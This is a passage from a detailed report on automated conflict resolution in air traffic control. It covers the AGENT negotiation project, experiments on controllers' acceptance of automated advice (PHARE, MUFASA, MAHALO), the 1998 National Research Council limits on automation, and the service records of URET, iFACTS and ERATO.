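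The published coordinates are not reliable enough to support more detailed conclusions. In the six-aircraft scenario, one aircraft covers about 1.4 miles in five minutes, or 16 knots, which must be a mistake. The coordinates for the smaller group look more realistic, but they put aircraft 1 and 4 about 4.5 miles apart horizontally and 600 feet apart vertically as they pass. That is already a loss of separation, although the method is supposed to start from a single pair in conflict.

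### What early agreement is worth

A simpler case shows how much an early agreement could save compared with a solution that the ground imposes late. Two airliners are at the same height, flying directly towards each other at 480 knots. If one turns by an angle θ with t minutes left, and the turn itself takes no time, they pass at a distance of

D = 16t × sin(θ/2)

If both turn right by the same angle, the distance is

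D = 16t × sin θ

The table gives the smallest turn that keeps the aircraft 5 miles apart, and the extra distance they fly if they return to their routes at the same angle after passing.

| Who turns | Time before closest approach | Angle | Total extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 300 seconds | 3.6° each | 0.3 miles |
| One | 300 seconds | 7.2° | 0.6 miles |
| One | 144 seconds | 15° | 1.3 miles |
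| Both | 72 seconds | 15° each | 1.3 miles |

The penalty for an early joint turn is about a quarter of that for a late one. The table also shows why the aircraft have a deadline. With AGENT's limit of 15 degrees, one aircraft acting alone has to start turning 144 seconds before the closest approach. If both cooperate, they can wait until 72 seconds before it. Changing height gives similar deadlines. At 500 feet a minute, one aircraft needs two minutes to gain 1,000 feet, and two aircraft moving apart need one minute. They must finish before they are within 5 miles of each other, so they have to start 19 seconds earlier.

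At 60 seconds, where AGENT's count ended, none of these manoeuvres would restore the full separation minimum. For fast aircraft meeting head-on, the ground would have to impose its solution well before then or use a steeper climb or sharper turn.

But even the slowest solution in the table adds only about 10 seconds of flying time, whether or not the aircraft share the delay. An airline would save only seconds by negotiating over an isolated pair, and would need a great many conflicts before the savings covered the cost of new equipment. The stronger argument for AGENT was safety in dense traffic, where a bad choice for one pair might leave a third aircraft unable to avoid a conflict.

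### The tests

The project tested its tools in a simulation platform called the Open Demonstrator, which it made freely available to other researchers. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* says that the team first checked each module separately, including those that detected conflicts, identified the group and generated compulsory solutions. The team then tested scenarios based on real traffic information.

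The 2017 study took its traffic from EUROCONTROL's record of the 26,225 flights planned over Europe on 16 January that year. The researchers selected the period from 17:00 to 19:00. Above 21,000 feet, they found 2,509 flights and 84 conflicts, from which they formed 20 clusters. Twelve of the clusters contained at least one aircraft besides the original pair. Above 25,000 feet, closer to AGENT's intended lower limit of 24,500 feet, they found 74 conflicts and formed 17 clusters, eight of which contained at least three aircraft.

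In the French simulations, only about one cluster in five had more than two aircraft. This figure is not directly comparable with AGENT's, because Granger and colleagues grouped aircraft that were in conflict, while AGENT's clusters included any aircraft nearby. The AGENT figures therefore measure how often a manoeuvre might need checking against other traffic, and are too high as an estimate of how often a group would have to negotiate.

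The study also left out conflicts in which one aircraft slowly catches up with another, although the same paper describes these as very frequent in fast en route traffic. To create its worst cases, the program used a wider area, 15 miles and 3,000 feet around the conflict, and let the aircraft there deviate from their planned routes. This was a sensible way to look for difficult groups in ordinary traffic, but it does not show how common they are.

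Piera told CORDIS that AGENT solved every conflict it detected in light traffic, and still did so after the team added 20% more simulated traffic. It could compute many workable solutions in less than a second, but fewer remained as the aircraft got closer. A group of aircraft might have 1,000 possible combinations five minutes before the closest approach and only 100 a minute later. If the number kept falling tenfold every minute, about one would remain two minutes before the closest approach.

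AGENT's tests are weaker evidence than the earlier simulations. If the number of conflicts grows with the number of pairs of aircraft, 20% more traffic means about 44% more conflicts, far below the loads iFly considered. The January sample also had only 84 conflicts, compared with 27,628 in the later American tests. AGENT's tests support the claim that such a negotiation is possible and quick to compute, but they give little evidence of how often it would fail in heavy traffic.

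A simulation of software agents also could not show whether pilots would approve a solution in time, or whether a controller would understand it quickly enough to replace it. Piera said the next step was to involve controllers and pilots and to use more realistic increases in traffic. The system would need further trials before pilots could use it, and Piera thought real-time use was still a long way off.

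### The suggested use for drones

Piera was more optimistic about drones, and told CORDIS that AGENT was ready for them to use in real time. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that results from drone missions confirmed AGENT's potential for U-space, the European set of services for managing drone traffic. Drones would suit the method in some ways, because their computers could accept a solution without waiting for a pilot and operators could fit the same software to a whole fleet.

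This potential is still far from a working service. A drone program would need its own separation distances, because 5 nautical miles is far too large for small aircraft flying over a city. The difficulty with uncooperative agents would remain if competing companies owned the drones.

More recent European work on drones in controlled airspace has concentrated on systems that let each aircraft detect and avoid others. A workshop presentation by EUROCONTROL (2026) describes exercises to validate two such systems, EUDAAS and ACAS Xu. Both can order horizontal and vertical manoeuvres, whereas TCAS can order only vertical ones, and both are also designed to handle cases in which the drone loses its radio link to the pilot. This work addresses some of the weaknesses in TCAS that AGENT also addressed, but the presentation does not indicate that the work grew out of AGENT.

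### Why AGENT stopped at simulation

The clearest documented reason that AGENT did not go beyond simulation is that it had only a two-year exploratory grant. The project ended on schedule with a simulation platform and a list of further work, and neither SESAR nor CORDIS reports a technical failure. A real trial with aircraft, pilots and controllers would plainly have needed another, much larger project, but this does not show that the idea was abandoned because the grant ended.

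Equipment would have been a serious obstacle to such a project. This is an inference, but iFly's researchers had already documented that airlines were likely to be reluctant to buy it. Erzberger's concept also depended on equipment, but negotiation requires every aircraft in the group to have a compatible computer and datalink. If one aircraft in ten lacked them and the traffic mixed at random, all the aircraft in a group of four would be equipped only 66% of the time, and all those in a group of six 53% of the time. The first airlines to buy the equipment would also benefit least from it.

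The division of responsibility in AGENT's design raises the same problem that RAND had raised about AERA, though there is no record that it stopped the project. The controller watches the aircraft negotiate and has to take over when they fail, which is when the fewest options remain. In the six-aircraft scenario, this could happen less than two minutes after the negotiation began. A program could calculate the compulsory solution in advance, but the controller would then be approving a solution to a problem that other people had been handling. If the aircraft then came too close, it might be hard to say whether the pilots, the controller or the software was responsible.

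The project had originally planned to extend the collision avoidance system TCAS. CORDIS's *Adaptive self-Governed aerial Ecosystem by Negotiated Traffic*, which lists the project's reports, refers to an enhanced version called E-TCAS that would communicate with other aircraft to avoid induced collisions. One advantage of this plan was that airliners already had TCAS on board. But TCAS has to work between aircraft of any airline, anywhere in the world, and it is useful as a last resort because it does not depend on the controller or the ground computers. Developers would have had to prove that an extension relying on ground calculations and long exchanges between aircraft left this independence intact. That would probably have made certification slow, although none of the project's published accounts gives certification as the reason it went no further.

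## Experiments with controllers who received automated advice

A program that only gives advice depends on controllers to accept it, but AGENT's simulations and the French and American ones included no controllers. From the 1990s onwards, European researchers tested such programs in human-in-the-loop simulations. In one of the most carefully designed simulations, controllers rejected about a third of the advice, although all of it would have resolved the conflict.

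### PHARE and the conflict that came back

The Programme for Harmonised Air Traffic Management Research in EUROCONTROL (PHARE) ran from 1989 to 1998 and brought together research centres in Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands with EUROCONTROL's experimental centre. Its aim was to handle the traffic expected between 2005 and 2015, which the planners put at 150% above the 1995 level. Ground computers and aircraft would use datalink to coordinate precise trajectories, while pilots and controllers would still make the decisions.

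Vormer, Mulder and van Paassen report in *Human Machine Aspects of Arrivals Management in Future Air Navigation Environments* that PHARE held experiments at Malvern in England in 1995 and at Braunschweig in Germany in 1996 and 1997. These experiments assumed that aircraft could navigate very accurately. Kesseler and Knapen (2000), in *Interactions*, describe a later, larger trial at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory. Twenty-five controllers from eight countries worked three sectors, and five more sectors fed traffic into them. Fifteen people acting as pilots flew up to 300 simulated aircraft, and real pilots flew a research aircraft. Some runs had twice the traffic of the busiest day of 1996. The controllers said they felt confident about handling the traffic expected for 2005 to 2015.

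The trial was a second attempt. The first had run into trouble partly because the team had combined tools that different laboratories had developed separately. One of these was HIPS, in which the controller dragged an aircraft's route clear of the no-go zones. HIPS had to redraw the zones instantly, so it used a quick, simplified trajectory prediction. The other tools needed a more accurate prediction, which was slower to calculate. When the controller pressed a button to check the new route, the more accurate program sometimes calculated the aircraft's turn differently, and the conflict reappeared.

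Controllers who wanted to disturb a flight as little as possible drew its new route along the edge of the no-go zone, where even a small difference between the two predictions mattered. They then had to return to a problem they thought they had solved, which disrupted the order they had planned for their other tasks. The controllers agreed that this was confusing. Kesseler and Knapen suggested making the quick prediction more cautious, so that solutions based on it would also hold under the accurate one. This would probably make detours slightly longer.

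The trial also showed how much work it takes to turn an algorithm into a usable tool. The controllers' display needed 221,000 lines of code, compared with 16,000 for the conflict probe. Even so, controllers seldom used the display's tables of incoming aircraft and preferred graphical information.

The controllers' confidence is encouraging evidence about the design, but it is an opinion formed in a simulator, where every part of the concept was available. In service, PHARE would have depended on datalink, because its solutions used points in the sky that a pilot could not know in advance. Two years after the programme ended, de Jonge (2000) wrote in *ATM/CNS* that European controllers still communicated with pilots almost entirely by voice and still found solutions to conflicts themselves.

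NASA's work with controllers included trials of the Center TRACON Automation System (CTAS), a set of tools for managing arriving traffic. One tool plans the order and times of arrivals, and others give advice on how to keep to the plan. Vormer and colleagues report that NASA changed the algorithms and improved the displays after intensive simulations with controllers. The National Research Council considered CTAS's advisory role a strength because it left required procedures unchanged. CTAS therefore provides little evidence about how controllers would work with a system such as Erzberger's resolver, which would send its solutions without their approval.

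### CORA and the search for a common style

EUROCONTROL's CORA (Conflict Resolution Assistant) project tried to make automated advice acceptable to controllers by basing it on controllers' past responses to conflicts. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes the plan for the first phase. The program would show an ordered list of possible solutions, based on the responses of a group of controllers, and the controller would choose one. For two aircraft on crossing routes, the list might put a turn behind the other aircraft first and a change of level second.

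This approach works best if controllers solve conflicts in similar ways. Kirwan and Flynn studied controllers' strategies for CORA in 2002, and later researchers have cited that study as evidence of such similarity. However, Westin, Borst and Hilburn warn in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* that studies which collect answers from groups may overstate agreement, because people tend to go along with one another. A list that reflects a group's habits may also put an individual controller's favourite solution near the bottom.

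In CORA, the program's solution might not match a controller's own, so it remained unclear whether a controller would accept advice from a program that solved conflicts exactly as that controller did.

### MUFASA's hidden replays

Researchers on the SESAR-funded project MUFASA (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation) answered this question by recording controllers' solutions and later presenting them as automated advice, rather than by building such a program. They used the term "strategic conformance" for the match between a program's way of solving problems and a controller's.

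Sixteen volunteers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. Twelve were en route controllers, three were near the end of their training, and one worked in a control tower. Westin's summary calls them experienced, but they averaged only two and a half years in the job.

In the first week, each controller worked through sixteen short traffic problems without advice. The researchers had made these from four original problems by rotating each one into four versions and renaming the points where aircraft entered and left. Every controller therefore solved each conflict four times without being told that the problems were repeated.

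The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recordings into advice. In the final week, the same controllers worked the same problems again, with what they believed was an automated assistant. In half the cases, it showed the controller's own earlier solution, and in the other half, a colleague's workable solution that differed in the aircraft moved, the type of instruction or the direction of the change. Afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

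Each run lasted two minutes, in a square sector 50 miles across with 3 to 14 aircraft. All the aircraft stayed at 29,000 feet, there was no wind, and the simulation ran at four times normal speed. When the advice appeared, the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. If the controller did nothing, the program dropped the advice in some runs and carried it out in others. This made no measurable difference, because controllers usually answered in five or six seconds.

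| Condition | Advice accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own solution | 75.0% | 4.9 s |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 s |
| Busy traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 s |
| Light traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 s |

The last two rows divide the same advice by traffic instead of by source. Controllers accepted 337 of 512 pieces of advice. Sixteen controllers with sixteen runs each would have received 256, so each probably went through the set twice. *MUFASA 2*, a TU Delft project page, gives 61 rejections of controllers' own solutions instead of 64. Neither discrepancy changes the main result, which is that controllers preferred their own solutions even when they thought a machine had produced them.

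Controllers accepted advice more often in busy traffic, and this effect was almost as large as that of a familiar solution. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. This makes the acceptance rate hard to interpret, because it can rise when the advice is better or when controllers don't have time to check it.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

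The 64 rejections were the most surprising result. The controllers might have been inconsistent, distrusted the machine, or not understood the reason for the advice on that display. The follow-up study by Westin and colleagues tested these explanations with fourteen Swedish volunteers, nine of them trainees.

To measure consistency, the researchers had each participant solve the same conflict four times. Two aircraft, A and B, were on routes that crossed at right angles. "The same solution" was hard to define because turning A behind B and turning B in front of A involve different aircraft, but A passes behind B either way. Ten of the fourteen participants were consistent every time by at least one of four definitions. Only three always chose the same aircraft and turned it to the right. A later analysis in Westin's thesis, covering all three of its experiments, similarly found that controllers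 were consistent in broad choices, such as whether to pass in front or behind, but not in the direction or exact angle of a turn.

Inconsistency probably explains some of the rejections at Shannon, but a rough calculation suggests that it does not explain them all. Controllers there rejected about 43% of their colleagues' solutions. Suppose they rejected their own earlier solutions only when they would have done something different that day, and rejected those at the same rate. To produce a 25% rejection rate, the share of replays that no longer matched would have to be

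0.25 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 58%

That would be a lot of inconsistency, and the instructions may have contributed to it. The researchers told controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and encouraged them to find one they preferred.

To test for distrust of machines, the researchers told five experienced Swedish controllers that some of the advice came from a controller and some from automation, although the solutions were the same. The controllers accepted 19 of 20, so their acceptance rate could not show a bias. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human advice as somewhat safer and more like their own. Some also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

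The nine trainees used two versions of the display, one of which showed more clearly where the other aircraft were. They found the clearer version easier to understand, but accepted the same amount of advice with both. They accepted 14 of the 18 pieces of advice that matched their own style (77.8%) and 12 of the 18 that did not (66.7%). A difference of two acceptances could easily be chance, so this is only weak support for the Shannon result.

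### MAHALO and the preferred margin

A later SESAR-funded project, MAHALO, replaced the replays with advice from computer models. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report on experiments with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They excluded two people's faulty data, leaving 18 Italian controllers, who averaged 21 years of experience, and 14 Swedish controllers, who averaged more than 16.

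Each controller first solved 36 conflicts, consisting of six situations repeated six times. The researchers used the results to prepare two kinds of advice. "Group" advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions. For "personal" advice, the researchers planned to train a separate network for each controller, but 36 solutions were too few, so they based the advice on consistent patterns in each person's solutions. A third kind, "optimised" advice, ignored controllers' habits and came from a program that learned by trial and error to avoid losses of separation with as little deviation from the route as possible.

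Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an automated agent that accepted aircraft, handed them over and issued routine clearances. When the agent predicted a conflict, it suggested a new heading for one aircraft. Controllers could accept or change the suggestion, and the Swedish group could also reject it. Each controller faced two conflicts nine times, once for each combination of the three kinds of advice and three amounts of explanation. The simplest display showed only the new heading, while the fullest added a diagram and a text that said how far apart the aircraft would pass.

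| Place and crossing angle | Passing distance in the optimised advice | Which advice controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 miles | Optimised, over personal and group |
| Italy, 134° | 7.7 miles | No overall difference |
| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised, over group |
| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 miles | Personal and group, over optimised |

Controllers did not always find personal advice more acceptable. In the first Italian conflict, they preferred the optimised program's advice, which took no account of their habits. It suggested an early, gentle turn of about 15 degrees and a fairly small passing distance. In Sweden, where the researchers had given the program different options, it suggested later action and a larger distance.

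Fuller explanations did not raise acceptance overall, and sometimes seemed to lower it. In the second Italian conflict, the researchers divided the controllers by how close their usual passing distance was to the optimised one. With the fullest explanation, the typical controller in the closer half left the distance unchanged, while the typical controller in the other half changed it by about 2.6 miles. This helps explain the lack of an overall gain, since controllers who know exactly what a program would do can more easily tell when they want something different. Westin and colleagues therefore argue that an explanation should help controllers make an informed decision, whether or not they accept the advice.

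They also conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but their results support only a narrower claim, that controllers respond better to advice close to the separation they prefer. The personalised advice only roughly imitated each controller, because it was based on six solutions to each conflict and most controllers had varied theirs. The researchers also compared many measures across two conflicts at each site, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. A more practical product might let each controller set a preferred passing distance and leave the rest to the program.

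### Safe advice and good advice

The crossing example from the fast-time simulations shows how much a preferred margin can matter. B had to lose 23 seconds to pass A at 5 miles. By the same formula, it would have to lose about 40 seconds to pass at 6.6 miles and about 81 seconds at 10.5 miles. All three solutions are legal, but a controller who usually aims for 7 miles might reject the first as uncomfortably tight and the last as wasteful.

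Solutions also differ in how long the controller must watch the aircraft. If the aircraft are due to pass at exactly 5 miles, the controller has to keep checking them until they have passed, because a small speed error would break the rule. If their courses diverge, the controller can turn to other traffic. Westin mentions diverging courses as one strategy that controllers may prefer to the shortest route, and it fits their habit of ensuring separation. A program that minimises delay does not account for the controller's attention unless its designers include it.

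Controllers also have habits that come from their equipment and surroundings. For example, they seldom use speed changes en route, although the MUFASA display made some of them more willing to. In real traffic they can also change an aircraft's level, so the ban on level changes in the Shannon experiment may have ruled out solutions that many of them would normally have chosen.

These findings conflict mainly with an assumption behind the fast-time results. Kupfer and colleagues' program resolved all 27,628 conflicts because every simulated aircraft flew the solution it received. Cleveland had 1,028 conflicts on the recorded day. If controllers there had to approve each solution and rejected a quarter of them, they would have to solve about 257 conflicts themselves. Each of their solutions would also change the traffic the program had planned for.

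The Shannon rejection rate may not apply at Cleveland, where controllers would have had different training and could have used levels. But a capacity forecast that assumes controllers accept all the advice describes a system that acts without their approval. For an advisory tool, the estimated saving has to account for the time controllers spend reading the advice, judging it and sometimes replacing it.

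### The monitoring problem

One response to these rejections is to let the system act without the controller's approval, while the controller supervises. The National Research Council's 1998 study examined the dangers of this approach and listed watching for unexpected, infrequent events among the things that controllers, like other skilled operators, do poorly. They are much better at solving problems when they have accurate information. Supervising a reliable system therefore gives controllers a task they do poorly, because they must watch for its rare failures.

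Skills also fade without practice. The study called this finding nearly universal, although nobody knew how quickly skills faded in air traffic control. It noted as an exception that a controller who relies on a program to predict flight paths may lose some ability to predict them mentally but become better at resolving conflicts, because the information is better.

The study described safety after a failure as a race between two times:

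margin = time available − time needed to recover

Automation can reduce the margin between the time a controller has and the time the controller needs. It may allow denser traffic, which leaves less time available, and it may make the controller less practised and less aware of the situation, which increases the time needed.

Suppose a failure leaves two minutes before two aircraft lose separation. The pilot of one aircraft needs 20 seconds to begin a descent of 1,000 feet, which takes another 40 seconds at 1,500 feet a minute. The controller then has 60 seconds to notice the problem, find the solution and give the instruction. A controller who has been handling the traffic might need 30 seconds, leaving a margin of 30 seconds. One who has been watching for two hours might need 70 seconds and give the instruction 10 seconds too late. If denser traffic cut the original two minutes to 90 seconds,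 even the first controller would have no margin.

The study warned planners not to base such calculations on typical response times, since the slowest ones may matter more. It also questioned precise figures for the equipment's reliability, because some failures cannot be foreseen. It gave the example of a construction worker who cut the power supply to New York's approach control facility with a digger.

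### The limits recommended in 1998

The National Research Council used a ten-step scale to describe how much of a decision a computer takes over. At step 1 the computer gives no help. At step 4 it suggests one solution, and at step 5 it also carries the solution out if the human approves. At step 6 the human has a limited time to veto the solution before the computer carries it out. At step 10 the computer acts alone and ignores the human.

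For tasks with little risk or uncertainty, such as handing an aircraft to the next controller, the study recommended high levels of automation. For riskier tasks, it recommended that the computer at most suggest a preferred solution (step 4). Giving an instruction to an aircraft is one of these riskier tasks because the pilot may misunderstand it or be unable to follow it.

The study also advised that when a program offers a single solution, the controller should carry it out by hand or by voice. Having to speak the clearance would encourage the controller to think about it. By this standard, AERA 2.01 was acceptable, but AERA 2.03 and Erzberger's concept automated too much. The "accept" button in the MUFASA experiment, which put the solution into effect immediately, would also have been too easy to press.

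A system could exceed these limits if its designers found ways to keep controllers alert, aware and skilled, and to recover from failures. The study also recommended that recovery not depend on skills that are likely to fade. This is hard to achieve because the obvious fallback is for controllers to keep aircraft apart by hand, which is the skill most likely to fade.

The limits slow the work. If a person has to consider and speak every clearance, the number of aircraft one controller can handle will rise much less than AERA's planners hoped. The study accepted this drawback on the basis of general research into skill and attention, and called for experiments on how controllers respond to rare emergencies. It acknowledged that its curve of recovery time against automation was hypothetical.

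The later experiments on acceptance did little to fill this gap. All the advice in the MUFASA experiment was workable, so controllers had no bad advice to catch. Like Spencer's two scenarios, sessions of a few hours are too short for many rare failures to occur by chance. Researchers can insert failures, but participants who know something may go wrong are likely to be more alert than controllers on an ordinary shift. Volunteers may also be more interested in new tools than their colleagues are.

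The Swedish controllers accepted 19 of 20 solutions, sometimes without agreeing with them. This could be encouraging, because the advice was safe, or worrying, because the same habit would lead them to accept bad solutions too. Westin raises a related concern that personalised advice may win trust unrelated to the program's reliability. A better test would measure how often controllers accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

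### Giving whole flights to the automation

Some researchers, including a group at Delft that has studied how to allocate flights, propose instead that the automation take complete charge of certain aircraft and the controller keep the rest. SESAR's "supervisor" arrangement could work this way.

Dividing the flights between the automation and the controller answers part of the objection to supervision. The controller would still give instructions throughout the shift, and so stay in practice, and would not have to approve a stream of advice. The automation could take the simplest flights, such as aircraft crossing the sector at a constant level, and leave the controller those that need more judgement.

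Dividing a sector's aircraft between a controller and automation is difficult because separation concerns pairs of aircraft. If the automation controls ten of twenty aircraft, it controls both aircraft in 45 pairs, the controller controls both in another 45, and each controls one in the remaining 100, which is more than half of all pairs. Giving the automation flights that seldom meet other aircraft would reduce the number of shared conflicts. The automation's aircraft could also always give way, but Irvine's simulations showed that an aircraft that has to give way sometimes has no clear path.

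None of these experiments divided the traffic by flight, with the automation handling some aircraft and the controller handling the rest. MAHALO's agent came closest, but it divided the work by task, doing routine jobs for all the aircraft and bringing conflicts to the controller. If the automation failed in a sector with twenty aircraft divided evenly by flight, the controller would suddenly have to handle all twenty, including the ten the automation had been handling. Without another backup, the sector could safely hold only as many aircraft as one person could take over at short notice, which would limit how much extra traffic the automation made possible.

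## Operating records of the tools that entered service

The programs that reached control rooms do less than most of the experimental ones. URET in the United States, iFACTS in Britain and ERATO in France leave the choice of manoeuvre to the controller. They show where aircraft may come too close, or which aircraft are relevant to a problem, and let the controller test an idea before acting on it.

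### How AERA shrank into URET

In *Adaptation and adoption of technologies*, a study for the FAA, Corker, Howard and Mooij (2005) traced how URET developed from AERA. They interviewed 21 people who had worked on en route systems, eighteen from the FAA and three from MITRE. The original aim was automation with very little human involvement. By 1995 the FAA wanted only a tool for answering requests. If a pilot asked for a shorter route, the controller would enter it and the program would check it for conflicts, hence the name User Request Evaluation Tool.

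The FAA installed a prototype at the Indianapolis centre in January 1996, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1998). Controllers there soon changed the design because they wanted the program to check for conflicts continuously, not only on request. They also told MITRE that they had no time to plan ahead unless the tool saved them work elsewhere. The radar associate, the second controller in an American sector, spent much of the day handling paper flight progress strips, each with the details of one flight, so MITRE added an electronic list of flights. One interviewee remembered the order differently, as the FAA had been trying to replace the strips since the early 1970s.

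*Analysis for Enabling Benefits at User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) Field Sites*, a MITRE report (Walker, 2004), describes the finished URET, which does roughly what AERA 1.01 would have done. URET adjusts its predictions to each aircraft's observed speed and rate of climb or descent. It looks up to 20 minutes ahead and on average gives a warning about 12 minutes before a predicted conflict. The controller can enter a trial change, see whether it causes a conflict, and send it to the centre's main computer with a click, but still has to tell the pilot. URET does not include AERA's later packages, in which the program suggested solutions and then sent them.

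FAA managers decided to buy a production version of URET in April 1997, before much of the evidence was available. GAO found that the figures on URET's accuracy covered only two centres and that nobody had independently validated them. An FAA laboratory began validating them that October and had not finished by January 1998. The production system entered service at six centres between December 2001 and April 2002, and at four more between August 2003 and February 2004.

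### Shorter routes and unread warnings

URET's best-documented benefit is shorter flights. By June 2004 controllers at the ten centres were entering about 13,400 more route changes a day than in the year before each centre received the tool, an increase of 48%. Each change saved about 4.5 nautical miles on average, so

13,400 × 4.5 ≈ 60,000 nautical miles a day

At $7 a mile, airlines would save about $420,000 a day. Walker estimated that the saving would reach $230 million a year once all twenty centres in the continental United States had URET.

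The total is uncertain, partly because it compares one summer month with the average for a whole year, and controllers at Jacksonville said that summer storms forced many reroutes. It also counts changes entered in the computer, so it would rise if controllers began to enter shortcuts that they used to give only by voice. Estimates for Indianapolis and Memphis together range from MITRE's 2.7 million miles a year to the FAA's 6.8 million.

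Some centres had URET for more than a year before others received it, so the later centres could have served as a control group. Walker's figures compare each centre only with its own past. Route changes rose by 55% at the first six centres and by 34% at the next four. Longer practice with the tool would explain this difference, but so would a general upward trend, since the first six had older baselines.

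Controllers made much less use of the conflict warnings, which were the purpose of a conflict probe. In 2004 Corker and colleagues watched 192 controllers in eighteen sectors at four centres (Cleveland, Kansas City, Washington and Indianapolis) for just over 48 hours. URET produced between 8 and 24 warnings an hour, or roughly 400 to 1,150 in all. Controllers used the tool to examine eight of them. They tested a route change without prompting 24 times, about once every two hours.

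Controllers blamed false alarms, which were worst where many aircraft were climbing or descending. The warnings were least reliable in heavy traffic, when controllers were busiest. A controller who turned an aircraft for a few minutes often didn't enter the turn, because the aircraft would soon return to its route. URET then predicted conflicts along a path the controller never intended.

Walker also found that many controllers ignored the warnings, partly because twenty minutes was too early for a controller concerned with the next few, and partly because the flight list did not show which other aircraft was involved. Controllers who ignored the warnings lost several minutes in which to act. MITRE analysed 37 losses of separation at Indianapolis and Memphis and found that, where the underlying data were reliable, URET had given an average of seven minutes' warning, compared with about two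 from the existing Conflict Alert.

### Did URET cause errors?

Some people in the FAA suspected that losses of separation had increased at the first centres to use URET. Corker and colleagues examined the official reports of "operational errors", the FAA's term for breaches of the separation standards.

| Centre | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | Reports in 2002 that named URET as a source of the error |
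|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis | 18 | 31 | 42 | 22 | 7 |
| Indianapolis | 57 | 47 | 46 | 61 | 15 |
| Cleveland | – | – | 61 | 62 | 14 |
| Kansas City | – | – | 28 | 23 | 10 |

They found no systematic trend. The four centres had 177 errors in 2001 and 168 in 2002, though these counts take no account of changes in traffic. (Ten of Cleveland's reports for 2002 are missing from the breakdown by cause.)

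In the last column, more than a quarter of the reports in 2002 named URET, while none did at Memphis or Indianapolis in 2001, when both centres already had the prototype. But controllers had a reason to mention URET in 2002, because the FAA had agreed with their union to give limited immunity for errors during its introduction. Walker cites an FAA review that found no case in which URET or its related tools were the main cause of an error. This is consistent with the reports, since a tool can contribute to an error without being its main cause.

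The reports are more useful for showing the kinds of error. Of those that named URET, 46% involved trouble finding something on the display and 24% involved communication. Only 2%, about one case, involved a controller disagreeing with the program's output. The flight list seems to have caused more trouble than the predictions. When the program sorted the list, a row could move while the controller was looking at the radar, and arranging the list by hand took more work as traffic grew. About half the controllers sorted by call sign, which put an airline's flights next to each other and made them easy to confuse.

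On three occasions, Corker also saw controllers enter a new clearance without giving it to the pilot, apparently because the display made the job look finished. In 1983, Lipps and Swedish had worried about the opposite mistake, in which a controller gives an instruction but never types it in.

Because the list saved so much work, centres more often staffed a sector with one controller. This left out the radar associate, whom URET's designers had meant to do the planning with the probe. Corker never saw a controller working alone use the tool to evaluate a route.

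### iFACTS at Swanwick

Britain's tool, whose full name is interim Future Area Control Tools Support, came from NATS's own research. FlightGlobal's *NATS demonstrates support system that can check for potential conflicts* describes a program that lets controllers check for conflicts up to 18 minutes ahead and warns them when a flight deviates from its plan. NATS expected it to be operating in the quiet season of 2008–9. BBC News' *Why air traffic control still needs the human touch* reports that it arrived in the main control room at Swanwick in November 2011.

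NATS gave 480 staff about 30,000 hours of training to introduce iFACTS, or more than 60 hours each. In the same year, its delays averaged 7.3 seconds per flight, about a tenth of the European average. This is good evidence that a busy centre can change its tools without much disruption. The effect of iFACTS itself is hard to judge from these figures because NATS published no comparison with similar traffic under the old system.

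Later claims are stronger but no better supported. NATS credits the tool with more capacity, better safety and shorter delays, but gives no figures for how much the tool contributed. A company announcement on Airport Suppliers' *Air Traffic Control Services* links the tool to a record low delay of 1.6 seconds per flight. Delay also depends on traffic, weather and staffing, any of which could easily have caused a fall of less than six seconds from an already low figure.

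### ERATO's choice of aircraft

In *Improving Air Traffic Control* (1994), the French researchers Gaillard and Leroux studied what makes the job hard under pressure, starting with the controller's attention. A controller normally assumes that each aircraft will behave as usual, for instance that a flight to Paris will begin its descent at about the usual place, and checks only a few signs to confirm it. This saves a great deal of thought. In heavy traffic, the controller may stop checking. Assessing one conflict, normally a quick task, can then stretch over seven or eight minutes because other problems keep interrupting.

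ERATO (En-Route Air Traffic Organizer) was meant to divide a crowded sector into problems small enough to think about. When the controller selects an aircraft, ERATO picks out the others that may conflict with it and those that would get in the way of the usual solutions. Suppose one aircraft is climbing through the level of another on a converging route. A controller might let the climb continue and watch it, turn one of the aircraft, or stop the climb until they have passed. A third aircraft flying alongside conflicts with neither, but ERATO would pick it out because it blocks a turn. AGENT later grouped aircraft on a similar principle, but it tested standard manoeuvres, whereas ERATO relied on controllers' habits.

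The first version of ERATO needed about 3,000 rules to select aircraft. AIRPAC had 98 rules for proposing complete solutions, which suggests that those early programs left out a great deal. When the sector held more than 25 aircraft, ERATO never selected more than 12. Gaillard and Leroux estimate that a controller can handle about 15 efficiently.

ERATO's designers deliberately left out automatic conflict detection and resolution. They argued that as long as controllers had to make any decisions, the tools should keep them in practice. A controller using ERATO would still work out whether there was a conflict and what to do about it, but with fewer aircraft to consider. Other functions let the controller drag an aircraft along its route to see where the others would be, try out a solution, or set a reminder to act at a certain point.

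A filter may leave out an aircraft that matters, so the designers made theirs cautious, accepting one or two unnecessary aircraft on the screen. They also added a check that would raise an alarm if an aircraft or a controller did something the rules had not anticipated. In 1994 they had not yet proved that this check worked, or that it would not overwhelm a busy controller with alarms.

### Twenty-four years to Brest

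In 1991, Leroux reported experiments on the ERATO model. The centre at Brest finished switching to the system on 18 December 2015, according to *ERATO* (2022), an account by France's civil aviation authority, the DGAC.

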